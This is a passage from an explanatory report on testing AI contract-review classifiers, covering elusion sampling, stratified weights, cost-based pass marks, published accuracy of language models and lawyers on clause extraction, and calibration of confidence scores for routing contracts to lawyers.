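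If the company wants a guarantee that holds wherever the misses are, choosing contracts more cleverly can't reduce the work by much. Reviewing 545 randomly chosen contracts and finding no misses is enough to rule out 50 or more misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of contracts that any method must review, even one that chooses each contract based on the labels so far. For a test that wrongly passes a classifier at most 5% of the time and passes a classifier with no misses at least 95% of the time, the minimum is an average of 168 contracts.

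Litigators long used a standard sample of 2,399 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), this is enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of 2 percentage points, and it led to "an odd fixation on the number". For the company, 2 percentage points would amount to 187 contracts, more than a third of all those with an exclusivity clause. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises describing a sample by its margin of error, because this implies that the recall estimate has the same margin.

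### Stratified samples and weights

The elusion test relies on the lawyers having judged the flagged contracts correctly. If they wrongly reject one in ten correct flags, they keep 405 clauses and overall recall is 81%, as calculated earlier. The elusion test gives 405 / (405 + 47), or 90%, because it does not cover the rejected flags, which contain the other 45 clauses.

Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, makes this criticism in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In his invented example, recall is 76% by an elusion test and 37% after accounting for the lawyers' own errors. In the Redgrave study, software and contract lawyers appeared to have found 100% of the relevant documents, based on an elusion sample. Recall was 64% when an expert labelled a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions. Plaintiffs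 benefit from stricter tests of what defendants hand over, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Forrest's preferred remedy is a stratified sample, which divides the documents into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. A 2018 order in a US antitrust case over broiler chickens required samples of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read. In later litigation against Uber and over insulin prices, courts rejected proposals to use an elusion sample alone.

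The results need reweighting because a sampled contract from a large group represents more contracts than one from a small group. Each sampled contract's weight is the number of contracts in its group divided by the number sampled from that group. The company might get the following results.

| Group | Contracts | Sampled | With the clause | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag confirmed by a lawyer | 405 | 200 | 200 | 2.03 | 405 |
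| Flag rejected by a lawyer | 235 | 100 | 19 | 2.35 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 9,360 | 1,000 | 5 | 9.36 | 47 |

The estimated recall of the classifier and lawyers together is 405 / (405 + 45 + 47), or 81%. Without the weights, the estimate would be higher, at 200 / 224, or 89%, because the sample underrepresents unflagged contracts.

The lawyers who label the sample should receive the three groups shuffled together. If they know a pile contains only unflagged contracts, they will expect to find nothing in it. They should not be the people who made the original decisions. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues say in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) that a recall estimate is valid only if the judgements behind it are independent of the process under test.

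Stratifying by score can give a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. Suppose 860 unflagged contracts scored just below the threshold and contain 35 of the 50 misses, while the other 8,500 contain 15. If the lawyers read 250 from the first group and 750 from the second, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about a quarter smaller than with 1,000 contracts drawn from all 9,360. They might find ten misses in the first group and one in the second. Weighting each miss by its group's size divided by the number read (3.44 and 11.33) gives an estimate of 46 misses. Using 11 in 1,000 as the elusion rate, without the weights, would give 103.

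Stratified sampling is worth the extra work for most contract clauses because they are much rarer than the relevant documents in Ahmadia and colleagues' main example. A quarter of the documents in that example are relevant, so a simple random sample of 1,600 contains about 400 of them. At the company's 5% prevalence, it would contain 80. Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample of the whole collection is enough in most cases, and it does avoid mistakes with weights.

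All these figures depend on the lawyers finding every clause in the contracts they label. If they find only 90% of the clauses, the upper limit of 109 misses becomes 121, and the lower limit on the classifier's recall falls from 80% to 79%.

### Setting pass marks

There is no recall figure that suits every category. Ahmadia and colleagues reject the common belief that a search is complete at 75% or 80%, and say that the target should depend on the stakes. For a company that leaves unflagged contracts unread, one way to set the pass mark is to compare the cost of reading a contract with the cost of missing a clause. Leaving the contracts unread makes sense as long as

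elusion rate < cost of reading one contract / cost of one miss.

Suppose a lawyer needs half an hour to read a contract, at $200 an hour. If a missed exclusivity clause has a 5% chance of causing a $200,000 dispute, a miss costs $10,000 on average, and the highest acceptable elusion rate is $100 / $10,000, or 1%. For a change-of-control clause that could cost the buyer of a business $100,000, the highest acceptable rate would be 0.1%, or nine misses in a pile of the same size. To show that the rate is that low, the company would have to read about 2,400 unflagged contracts without finding a single miss. It may decide to have its lawyers look for this clause themselves.

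The costs are guesses, but writing them down forces the company to explain why one category needs a stricter test than another. A recall target also needs a limit on the number of flags, since a classifier that flags every contract has a recall of 100%.

Chatrath and colleagues approve a system only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability reaches the target, and they allow a verdict of "insufficient evidence". The company's elusion test shows why that verdict is useful. Five misses in 1,000 contracts suggest an elusion rate of 0.5%, well under the pass mark of 1%, but the upper 95% limit is 1.05%, so the test shows neither that the classifier is good enough nor that it isn't. Four misses would have been a pass. A classifier with 50 misses has only about a 38% chance of passing if the lawyers read 1,000 contracts, compared with about 70% if they read 2,000.

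If a classifier fails its test, the company needs a new labeled sample for the next one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that lowering the threshold and scoring the same sample again voids the guarantee, because the labels have then influenced the classifier they are supposed to judge. This is true even if the company learned only that the classifier failed. The company may still use the old labels to improve the classifier.

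Repeated testing also causes bias even when nobody changes the system. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, examine searches in which reviewers keep reading until the recall estimated from a labelled sample reaches their target. Some searches stop too early because the sample happened to be favourable. In a simple case with a target recall of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, average recall at the stopping point is about 45%.

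The company can compare several thresholds without this problem if it chooses them in advance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a method in which the company first tests the lowest threshold, which flags the most contracts. If that passes, the company tests the next one up, and continues until one fails. It then releases the classifier with the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the ordinary 95% level, because the company will release the classifier with too high a threshold only if the first threshold that is too high passes by mistake.

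Testing many categories at once raises the risk that some will pass by chance. If all 41 *CUAD* categories were just short of their pass marks, about two would still pass. Showing with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is at most 5% requires a sample of 59 contracts with no misses. For 95% confidence in ten such results together, each result needs a sample of 104.

Ahmadia and colleagues advise litigants either to avoid promising a specific pass mark or to agree on a way to change it for good cause, because document collections are unpredictable and a better result may cost more than it is worth. A company can follow this advice and still keep the test credible if it records the original mark, the result and the reason for accepting a lower result.

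### Categories too rare to test

Some clauses are so rare that no affordable sample contains enough of them to test the classifier on. Tekin's 102 test contracts included one with a source code escrow clause and none with a price restriction. If ten of the company's 10,000 contracts had a source code escrow clause, a random sample of 2,780 would contain about three.

If none of the 2,780 sampled contracts has the clause, the company can still be 95% confident that fewer than ten contracts in the portfolio do. If the clause matters little, the company may not need to look further.

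For a clause that matters more, the lawyers can look for further examples by keyword, in other portfolios or in public filings. These examples can reveal a serious fault, such as a classifier that never flags the category. But the lawyers can't use them to estimate recall for the portfolio, because a keyword search finds clauses with the usual wording, which the classifier is also likely to find. The lawyers can also paraphrase known clauses or add OCR errors to them, and check whether the classifier still recognises them, but variants of one clause only provide evidence about that clause.

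If the evidence for a category is still insufficient, the company should record the category as untested and not take the absence of a flag to mean that the contract lacks the clause. A correct flag is still useful because it shows the lawyer the clause.

### What testing costs a small user

At half an hour and $100 per contract, labelling 2,780 contracts takes 1,390 hours and costs $278,000. Labelling the 1,000 contracts in the elusion test costs $100,000. Few small firms could pay for either, and critics may reasonably say that such tests limit these tools to large organisations.

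For large portfolios, the objection is weaker than these figures suggest. Reading all 9,360 unflagged contracts would cost $936,000, so even an expensive test can save money. One random sample can test every category if the lawyers label all the categories as they read. Lewis and colleagues also found that a larger sample usually lowers the total cost of a search. With a small sample, reviewers have to keep reading well past their target to be sure they have reached it, and the extra reading costs more than the extra sampling would have. Similarly, a company with a small test sample has to set a low threshold to be sure of passing, and then pays lawyers to read the additional false flags.

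For small portfolios, the objection is largely right. Suppose a firm has 300 contracts, and its classifier flags 20, of which 14 contain the clause. A lawyer reads 60 of the other 280 and doesn't find the clause in any of them. The classifier could still have missed 12 contracts, so recall could be as low as 54%. Reading the remaining 220 would take 110 hours and make the estimate unnecessary. If the stakes justify that time, the firm should read everything and use the classifier to check its lawyers' work, so that lawyers still read any contract the software misses.

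Small users can also share the work of testing. Several firms with similar contracts could pool a labelled test set, or a vendor could test its product on contracts from many customers. Each firm would still need to check the classifier on its own contracts, but a small sample could be enough to catch gross failures. If a firm reviews 60 unflagged contracts and finds none that contain the clause, the elusion rate is probably below 5%. A sample of that size would expose a classifier that cannot read the firm's scans, if the clause is common in them. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a one-page validation plan enough for a simple matter.

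## How accurate classifiers and lawyers have proved to be

Published results show roughly what accuracy to expect and which clauses need the closest checking, but they cannot replace a test on the company's own contracts. In the largest recent test on public contracts, language models from 2024 and 2025 missed 4.5% to 18% of the clauses present and reported a clause in 8% to 19% of the cases where there was none. In the few direct comparisons, software did about as well as lawyers or better, but companies that sell such software ran most of the comparisons.

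### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

The newest scores measure broader skills than finding clauses. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (November 2026), a paper on the economics of legal services, collects several of them. The best accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal-reasoning tasks, rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. The best score that month on ContractBench, which tests judgement in contract review against criteria weighted by attorneys, was 58%.

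Systems score much lower when they have to get everything right. On a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, the best system met every criterion in about 25% of matters in October, up from 7% in May. In a separate run of the benchmark in June, the best model without added legal software met about 83% of individual criteria. The two figures are compatible, because a system that meets each criterion 83% of the time would meet eight independent criteria together only 23% of the time.

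Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) come closer to the company's problem in *Thomson*. They work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal tools, and in August they compared ten models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average scores on contract understanding ran from 68% to 77%. One of the tests turns *CUAD* into 3,598 yes/no questions, the form the company would use to ask about exclusivity. But the company can't tell from an average over several tests how many clauses a model would miss.

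Finding a clause is also easier than explaining why it matters. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) gave models a business scenario and one clause from a Japanese government model contract, and asked them to identify the risks to the client. The October test used 93 clauses, each with a checklist of three to six points drawn from the official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, covered 47.5% of the points. The open models, which users can run on their own machines, covered 17% to 27%. In one example, Shin's own model gave a fluent general review of a trademark licence but did not mention that misuse by the licensee could lead to cancellation of the trademark. Claude Opus 5.5 also condensed the commentary into the checklists and graded the answers, so its score may be too high. Even so, a system that flags every exclusivity clause may leave most of the legal analysis to the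 lawyer.

### Misses and false flags on public contracts

Tekin's September 2026 study found that an older model often flagged clauses that weren't there. The model was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, further trained on *CUAD*. Tekin tested it on all 41 clause categories in each of 102 contracts. In 2,938 cases, the contract had no clause in the category being tested, so the model should have returned nothing. It returned text in 1,335 of those cases, or 45.4%.

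The rate of false flags varied widely between categories. The model raised none for governing law, but it flagged exclusivity in 19 of the 69 contracts without such a clause. At that rate, the company would get about 2,600 false flags instead of 190. For change of control, the model flagged 75 of the 76 contracts without the clause, so a buyer's lawyers would have to open nearly every contract. This is partly because Tekin chose the thresholds for recall alone.

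The category results are uncertain because they are based on few contracts. The model made no false flags on the 19 test contracts that lacked a governing-law clause, but with so few contracts, the true false-flag rate could be as high as 17%. Only 18 of the 41 categories had at least 20 contracts with the clause and at least 20 without it.

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested newer models on all 510 *CUAD* contracts. Each model received the full contract with definitions of the 41 categories and had to return the relevant passages or report that there were none. The last column of the table shows what precision would be for the company, where 5% of contracts have the clause.

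| Model | Released | Misses | False flags | Accuracy | Precision at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 4.5% | 19.1% | 85.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 88.3% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 10.8% | 13.4% | 87.5% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 18.0% | 7.7% | 89.0% | 36% |

Llama 3.3 has the highest accuracy and the most misses. It missed 52.8% of clauses that set amounts or limits, such as liability caps. Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest accuracy but would suit the company best if its lawyers read every flagged contract. It would miss about 23 of the 500 exclusivity clauses but raise about 1,800 false flags. These estimates are based on averages over 41 categories, so the actual figures for exclusivity could be quite different.

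The study's 249,252 outputs come from running four models three times each on the same 510 contracts. Repeated runs gave almost identical results, so the number of contracts is a better measure of how much evidence the study provides. The experts' answers for all 510 contracts have been online since 2021.

Yadav and Gurugubelli also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the text that the models returned for clauses they had correctly found. It had to reject any extract that left out even one exception, and between 51% and 57% of the extracts failed. The failure rate was 65% to 74% for obligations and numerical terms, compared with 29% to 35% for dates and periods. For exclusivity, it averaged 79% across the four models. Nobody compared Gemini's verdicts with those of lawyers. The rates probably overstate how often an extract would mislead a lawyer, but they are a good reason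 to read the clause in the contract.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B each produced faulty extracts about 52% of the time, but Qwen3-32B more often left out conditions, while GPT-5.2 more often added them. If a model drops the words "within 50 miles" from a promise not to compete, a lawyer who reads only the extract will think the promise is much broader than it is.

Yadav and Gurugubelli tested a second check by software, in which several copies of Gemma 4, a 2026 model, challenged and defended each extract from 120 contracts. False flags fell from 524 to 287 and the share of clauses missed fell from 15.8% to 14.4%, but the number of faulty extracts barely changed, from 642 to 641. The copies could establish that a clause was absent, but they repeated the original model's misreadings of clauses that were present.

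### Large and small models on exact terms

In May 2026, Lincoln and colleagues compared Onit's small model, Olava Extract, with five large commercial models. The test covered 24 public contracts and 26 fields, such as the parties, the renewal term and the contract's value. At least two lawyers labelled each contract and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements, producing 508 labels. Onit sells contract software, so it has an interest in the outcome.

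| Model | Released | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 2026 | 81.2% | 87.4% | 0.842 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 78.3% | 86.0% | 0.820 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 77.7% | 86.2% | 0.817 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 74.5% | 85.5% | 0.796 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 69.3% | 89.8% | 0.783 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 68.6% | 90.2% | 0.779 |

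Lincoln and colleagues conclude that a small specialised model can compete with much larger ones, and their results support that. The results don't establish that Onit's model is the best, because its lead in F1 is 0.022 and the paper gives no confidence intervals. With 508 labels, the margin of error on recall alone is about 3 percentage points, and probably wider because labels from the same contract are not independent. GPT-5.4 had the lowest F1 but the highest recall. It missed about 50 of the labelled items, compared with 64 for Onit's model, so a buyer worried about misses might prefer it.

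The choice of contracts also raised every model's precision. Onit used only contracts in which a preliminary search had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so the models had few chances to report a field that wasn't there.

### ContractEval and the first CUAD results

*ContractEval* (August 2025) tested 19 models on the 102 *CUAD* test contracts. GPT-4.1 mini had the best F1, at 0.644. Newer models have superseded all 19, but the paper's scoring still shows how a single figure can mislead. The paper reports 4,128 contract-question pairs, although 41 categories in 102 contracts would make 4,182, the number Tekin counts.

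*ContractEval* counts an answer as correct only if it covers the whole passage that the experts marked, so returning two of three marked sentences counts as a miss. The paper separately reports how often a model wrongly answered "no related clause" as a proportion of "test cases", which could mean all pairs or only those with a clause.

The denominator must be the pairs that have a clause. About 30% of pairs have one, so if the denominator were all pairs, a model that never found a clause would score about 30%. One version of Qwen3 8B scored 30.6%, but its F1 was 0.475, which is impossible for a model that finds nothing.

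The paper also gives F2, a variant of F1 that puts more weight on recall. If both scores pool all the pairs, readers can calculate precision and recall from them. They can then calculate the share of false flags, because 30% of the pairs have a clause.

| Model (all 2025) | F1 | Recall, whole passage | Precision | Wrong "no related clause" | False flags where no clause exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
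| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.644 | 70% | 59% | 7.2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 62% | 45% | 2.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.497 | 71% | 38% | 1.1% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 31% | 13% | 0.0% | 85% |

GPT-4.1 mini wrongly marked the clause as absent in 7.2% of the pairs that had one. It failed on 30% of these pairs in total, and in the other failures it returned some text but not the full passage. The company only needs to know whether a clause is present, so the relevant miss rate is between 7.2% and 30%, depending on how often the returned text came from the wrong clause.

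*ContractEval* calls Gemma 3 4B's 0.0% rate of missing clauses outright impressive for a small model. However, the calculation suggests that the rate was low because the model usually returned text whether or not there was a clause, including for about 85% of the pairs that had none.

The 2021 *CUAD* results are now of historical interest. The best model then had a precision of 44% at 80% recall, so it missed a fifth of the marked passages and more than half of what it returned was wrong.

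### Comparisons with lawyers

In 2018, LawGeex, a company that sold contract review software, published the best-known comparison of software and lawyers. Its product and 20 lawyers looked for legal issues in five confidentiality agreements. The software's average accuracy was 94%, and the lawyers' was 85%. LawGeex ran the test itself, on a type of contract that its product was built to review.

Twenty lawyers are enough to show that people vary, but they all read the same five agreements, so one agreement with unusual wording would affect a fifth of the score. The result is evidence that software could match lawyers on a short, standardised contract. It offers little guidance on supply agreements with exclusivity clauses deep in the text.

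*Better Call GPT* (January 2024) comes from Onit researchers, some of whom also worked on the May 2026 study. It compared language models available by the end of 2023 with junior lawyers and outsourcing staff on procurement contracts. According to Lincoln and colleagues, the models were at least as accurate as the people, and worked faster and more cheaply. Senior lawyers provided the answer key but did not always agree with one another, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings. A small difference in scores is therefore weak evidence that a model is more or less accurate than a junior lawyer.

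*Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) describes a larger comparison, in which Harvey used more than 4,000 data points to test its own tool against transactional attorneys it had hired. Harvey's legal staff settled every disagreement between the tool and the attorneys, and checked a sample of the answers on which they agreed. De la Roche reports that specialised models perform competitively with the attorneys, and that lawyers using the tool did better than either alone. Harvey's earlier work had found that general language models identified only 65% to 70% of the valid deal terms. The answer key depends on the judgement of Harvey's own employees, although checking a sample of the agreed answers reduces one source of bias.

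Vals AI, an evaluation company, ran a more independent test in 2025. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, it covered five legal tools and seven tasks, and compared the tools with lawyers from the legal services provider Cognia Law. Harvey's tool did best overall, but an overall ranking doesn't show which tool or lawyer is best at finding clauses.

Academic research fills few of these gaps. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the peer-reviewed studies of legal AI are too few, and their tasks too different, for a lawyer to judge a tool for the matter at hand. The comparisons with lawyers do undermine the assumption that a lawyer's reading is a reliable standard for software to meet. If lawyers overlook 15% of the issues in a short agreement, the company should measure its own reviewers' accuracy as well as its classifier's.

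### Why scores on the same contracts differ

Several of these studies use *CUAD*, but their results seem very different, partly because they use different rules for deciding whether an answer matches the label. Suppose the experts marked an exclusivity clause of 40 different words, and a model returns 30 of them, leaving out an exception at the end. Whether this counts as a match depends on the rule.

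| Study | Rule | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tekin | Shared words make up at least half of all the words in the two passages | Correct |
| Lincoln and colleagues | The answer overlaps with the marked passage | Correct |
| *ContractEval* | The answer covers the whole marked passage | Miss |
| Yadav and Gurugubelli | The model reports the clause as present, and an AI grader then compares the content | Found, but the extract is faulty |

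*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) instead calculates F1 on the words themselves, which would give this answer 0.86. The November study tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models from 2025.

The amount of text a model has to search also matters. In that study, the model has to pick out a passage of about 100 words containing the answer from among distracting passages. *ContractEval* supplies the whole contract, which can be up to 301,000 characters long. Tekin's model, which reads a contract in short windows, recovered 89% of the marked passages in the second-shortest quarter of documents and 76% in the longest quarter. Longer contracts may also contain harder clauses, so length alone may not explain the drop.

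Prompts and settings can change a result more than the choice of model. In *ContractEval*, switching on step-by-step reasoning cut the F1 of Qwen3 4B from 0.411 to 0.075 but barely changed that of Qwen3 8B. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) compares the company's product, which checks a contract against one requirement at a time, with general models that received all the requirements at once. LegalOn's product did better, but the test cannot separate the effect of its legal training from that of checking one requirement at a time.

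Any average depends on the mix of categories. Tekin's precision of 8.2% rises to 23.2% if every category counts equally, because the categories with the worst precision produce a lot of output. The same model will score better on a test with many questions about governing law than on a test with many questions about change of control.

Results also depend on who grades the work and what they measure. LegalOn's figures come from an AI judge that chose the better of two reviews in 3,282 comparisons. This measures preference, and the preferred review may still be wrong. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two legal experts graded answers to 300 questions about Australian tenancy law. Two configurations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, were both 83.7% accurate, but one made serious errors, such as citing the wrong law or inventing a deadline, in 11.7% of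 its answers and the other in 8.0%. The task was answering tenants' questions, but two contract classifiers with equal accuracy could differ in a similar way.

### Clauses and errors that recur

Models do best on short facts that nearly every contract states in similar words. In Onit's test, all six models scored an F1 of at least 0.97 on identifying the parties and at least 0.92 on governing law. GPT-4.1 mini reached about 0.9 on both in *ContractEval*, and even Tekin's old model had a precision of 96% on governing law.

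Amounts of money are much harder for models. No model in Onit's test exceeded an F1 of 0.476 on annual contract value, which a reader often has to work out from several terms. Yadav and Gurugubelli found high error rates on liability caps and minimum purchases, even though their prompt explained what did not count as such a clause. They suspect that models fall back on typical values from other contracts. LegalOn reports a related error, in which a model confirms that a contract limits a rent increase but doesn't check whether the limit is within the client's policy.

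Evidence on dates and deadlines is mixed. Yadav and Gurugubelli's models made their fewest content errors on these, while no model in Onit's test exceeded 0.737 on the date of signature. Onit's scoring did not convert dates to a common format, so a correct date written differently could count as wrong. F1 on the notice period for stopping a renewal was near zero in *ContractEval*, but five of Onit's six models scored a perfect 1.0 on a similar field. Newer models may handle that clause better, or the difference may come from the scoring and the small number of examples.

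Models usually score badly on rare clauses, partly because precision falls as clauses become rarer. Tekin's model had a precision of 1.5% on the rarest third of categories and 23.5% on the most common third, but its recall differed far less, at 78% and 84%. The company should therefore check recall and the false-flag rate separately before concluding that a model can't recognize a rare clause.

The most persistent error is recognising a clause's topic but getting its legal effect wrong. For example, a clause that rules out liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance for a breach) uses the same vocabulary as one that awards them. LegalOn describes models that accept any right to assign a lease when the client requires a right to assign without consent. Exceptions cause similar errors. Tekin's model reported an exception to a competitive restriction in all 86 contracts that had none, and in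 Yadav and Gurugubelli's study, 77% of the extracts for that category were faulty. An exception to an exclusivity clause can determine whether the company may sign with a second supplier.

Lawyers' mistakes are less systematic than models'. De la Roche found that skilled attorneys made one-off slips, such as swapping buyer and seller or skipping a phrase that changed a clause's meaning. The models made assumptions about documents that a contract mentioned but did not include, and they read some questions too literally. Asked what a lease required before assignment, a model might answer "consent and notice", on the grounds that a tenant has to give notice to ask for consent, while the lawyers answered "consent".

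## Using confidence scores to decide what a lawyer reads

The company's lawyers read all 640 flagged contracts and may have time for some of the other 9,360. The company can use the confidence scores to choose which of these they read, because contracts with a missed clause tend to score higher than contracts without one. If the lawyers picked contracts at random instead, they would find few of the 50 misses.

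### How routing works

Suppose the classifier's score is the probability that a contract contains an exclusivity clause. Contracts above the flagging threshold go to a lawyer. The company sets a second, lower threshold, and any unflagged contract above it also goes to a lawyer, who looks for a clause that the classifier missed. The company accepts the rest as free of exclusivity clauses without anyone reading them.

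Two figures describe the result:

coverage = accepted outputs / all outputs

error rate among accepted outputs = wrong accepted outputs / accepted outputs

Researchers also call the second figure selective risk. The company accepts only unflagged contracts, so here selective risk equals the elusion rate of the accepted contracts. The table shows both figures for different thresholds.

| What the lawyers read | Accepted unread | Coverage | Misses accepted | Error rate | Clauses that reach a lawyer |
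|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 640 flagged contracts | 9,360 | 93.6% | 50 | 0.53% | 90% |
| Also the next 860 by score | 8,500 | 85% | 15 | 0.18% | 97% |
| Also the next 1,500 | 7,000 | 70% | 3 | 0.04% | 99.4% |
| Everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | – | 100% |

A lower threshold reduces the error rate, but it also reduces coverage, and each further reduction finds fewer missed clauses per contract read. In the first 860 extra contracts, the lawyers find one missed clause for every 25 they read. In the next 1,500 they find one in 125, and in the last 7,000 one in about 2,300. The early rates are higher because the scores determine which contracts the lawyers read first. If they read 2,360 unflagged contracts at random, they would find about 13 of the 50 missed clauses instead of 47.

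### When a contract is worth reading

In the earlier examples, a lawyer needed half an hour and $100 to read a contract. A lawyer who looks only for exclusivity might need 15 minutes, or $50. A missed clause still costs the company $10,000 on average. If *p* is the probability that the clause is present, leaving the contract unread has an expected cost of *p* × $10,000, while reading it costs $50. The company should therefore send an unflagged contract to a lawyer when

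*p* × cost of a miss > cost of review.

This is true when *p* is above $50 / $10,000, or 0.5%. If the lawyer would find the clause only nine times out of ten, the threshold rises to 0.56%.

By this rule, the lawyers should read the first two groups of unflagged contracts, where 4.1% and 0.8% contain the clause, and leave the last 7,000 unread. The extra reading costs $118,000 and the three remaining misses cost $30,000, for a total of $148,000. Without scores, the company would have to treat all 9,360 contracts alike. Reading none would cost $500,000 in misses, and reading all of them would cost $468,000.

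The release test compared the same cost ratio with the average elusion rate of a whole pile, and an average can hide contracts worth reading. After the lawyers have read the first 860 contracts, the remaining 8,500 have an elusion rate of 0.18%, well below the limit. But 1,500 of those would cause $120,000 of losses if left unread, which is more than the $75,000 it would cost to read them.

### Checking and repairing the probabilities

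The cost rule works only if about one in 200 of the contracts with a score of 0.5% really contains the clause. To check this, the company groups labelled contracts by score and compares each group's average score with the share that contain the clause. The result is called a reliability table. Suppose the classifier's raw scores give this one:

| Group | Contracts | Average score | Share with the clause | Gap (percentage points) |
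|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640 | 80% | 70.3% | 9.7 |
| Next by score | 860 | 1% | 4.1% | 3.1 |
| Next by score | 1,500 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 |
| Lowest scores | 7,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.02 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of contracts in each group:

expected calibration error = sum of (contracts in group / all contracts) × gap.

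The calibration error for this table is only 1.0 percentage point. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 2.0% for a model that topped a public leaderboard in October, and none of the other top ten models had a lower error. But the 1,500 contracts in the third row have an average score of 0.1%, so the company would leave them unread and lose $45,000 more than it saved. The gap in that row adds only 0.1 points to the calibration error.

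The cost rule depends on estimates at low probabilities, where test data are thinnest. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged contracts would include about 750 of the 7,000 with the lowest scores. If none of the 750 contained the clause, the upper 95% limit on the share of the group with the clause would be 0.4%, just below the threshold. Finding the clause in one contract would raise the limit to 0.63%, and the chance of finding it in at least one is about 29%. Measuring a share near 0.5% to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 3,060 contracts with similar scores. Reviewing that many at $50 each would cost more than the $148,000 for the extra reading and the remaining misses.

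The company can manage with less precision because it only needs to know whether a group is above or below 0.5%. It can take most of its sample from scores near the threshold, weight the results to correct for this, and read every group that it cannot show to be below 0.5%.

If the scores are wrong but in roughly the right order, the company can correct them using labelled contracts kept out of both training and testing. One method, isotonic regression, replaces each raw score with the share of classifications that were right at about that score, while ensuring that a higher raw score never gives a lower probability. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) used 500 labelled support tickets to correct the confidence scores of each of eight language model configurations. This reduced their calibration errors from 33–59% to 1–5%.

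Recalibration cannot make a confidence score useful for routing if the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones. In Gupta's study, GPT-4o mini with examples in its prompt gave a confidence of 100% for every ticket, although only 46% of its answers were correct. After recalibration, its confidence was 48% for every ticket, which is close to its true accuracy but useless for deciding which answers to review. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) makes the same point in general terms. A classifier that gave all 10,000 of the company's contracts a score of 5% would be perfectly calibrated if the true rate across them were 5%, but its scores would not help decide which contracts a lawyer should read.

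In practice, a model can have a good probability score even when its confidence is a poor guide to which outputs a lawyer should read. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested two models that choose between moderation decisions and report their confidence. One of them, Laya, had a competitive Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) on one dataset, but its confidence was poor at separating right decisions from wrong ones. The company should therefore check the error rate among accepted outputs as well as the calibration error.

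### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Unlike a trained classifier, a general language model answers in text, so the company has to get a confidence score another way. It can read the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no" when it generated the answer. It can ask the model to state a confidence between 0 and 100. Or it can ask the question several times, using the same model or different ones, and count how often the answers agree.

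Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) compared these methods in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They tested Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, on four collections of short texts such as film reviews and product searches. The second column of the table gives the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random would score about 50%.

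| Source of confidence | Correct answer ranks higher | Cost relative to the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four runs | 57% | 4.0 |
| Probability of the answer token | 62% | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 66% | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four runs | 68% | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence for the two likeliest answers | 69% | 2.3 |

None of these signals is strong, and their ranking depends on the measure. On another measure, agreement ranked first or last of the five methods depending on how Merdjanovska and colleagues drew the curve between the few thresholds available. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) audits earlier comparisons of this kind and finds gaps in how they describe their methods. At least one does not explain how it combined token probabilities when an answer had several tokens.

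The company may not be able to choose which type of confidence score it uses. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't return token probabilities. A model's stated confidence is always available, but it takes very few values. On one dataset, Qwen3-32B used only eight, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. A user who rejected 23.6% of the answers got 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next available threshold meant rejecting 39.7%. Weighting each digit of the stated number by its token probability produced values in between, so rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98% accuracy.

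The model's highest stated confidence on that dataset was 98%. The company's cost rule accepts a "no clause" answer only at 99.5% confidence or higher, so it would accept none of these answers if it used uncorrected scores like these.

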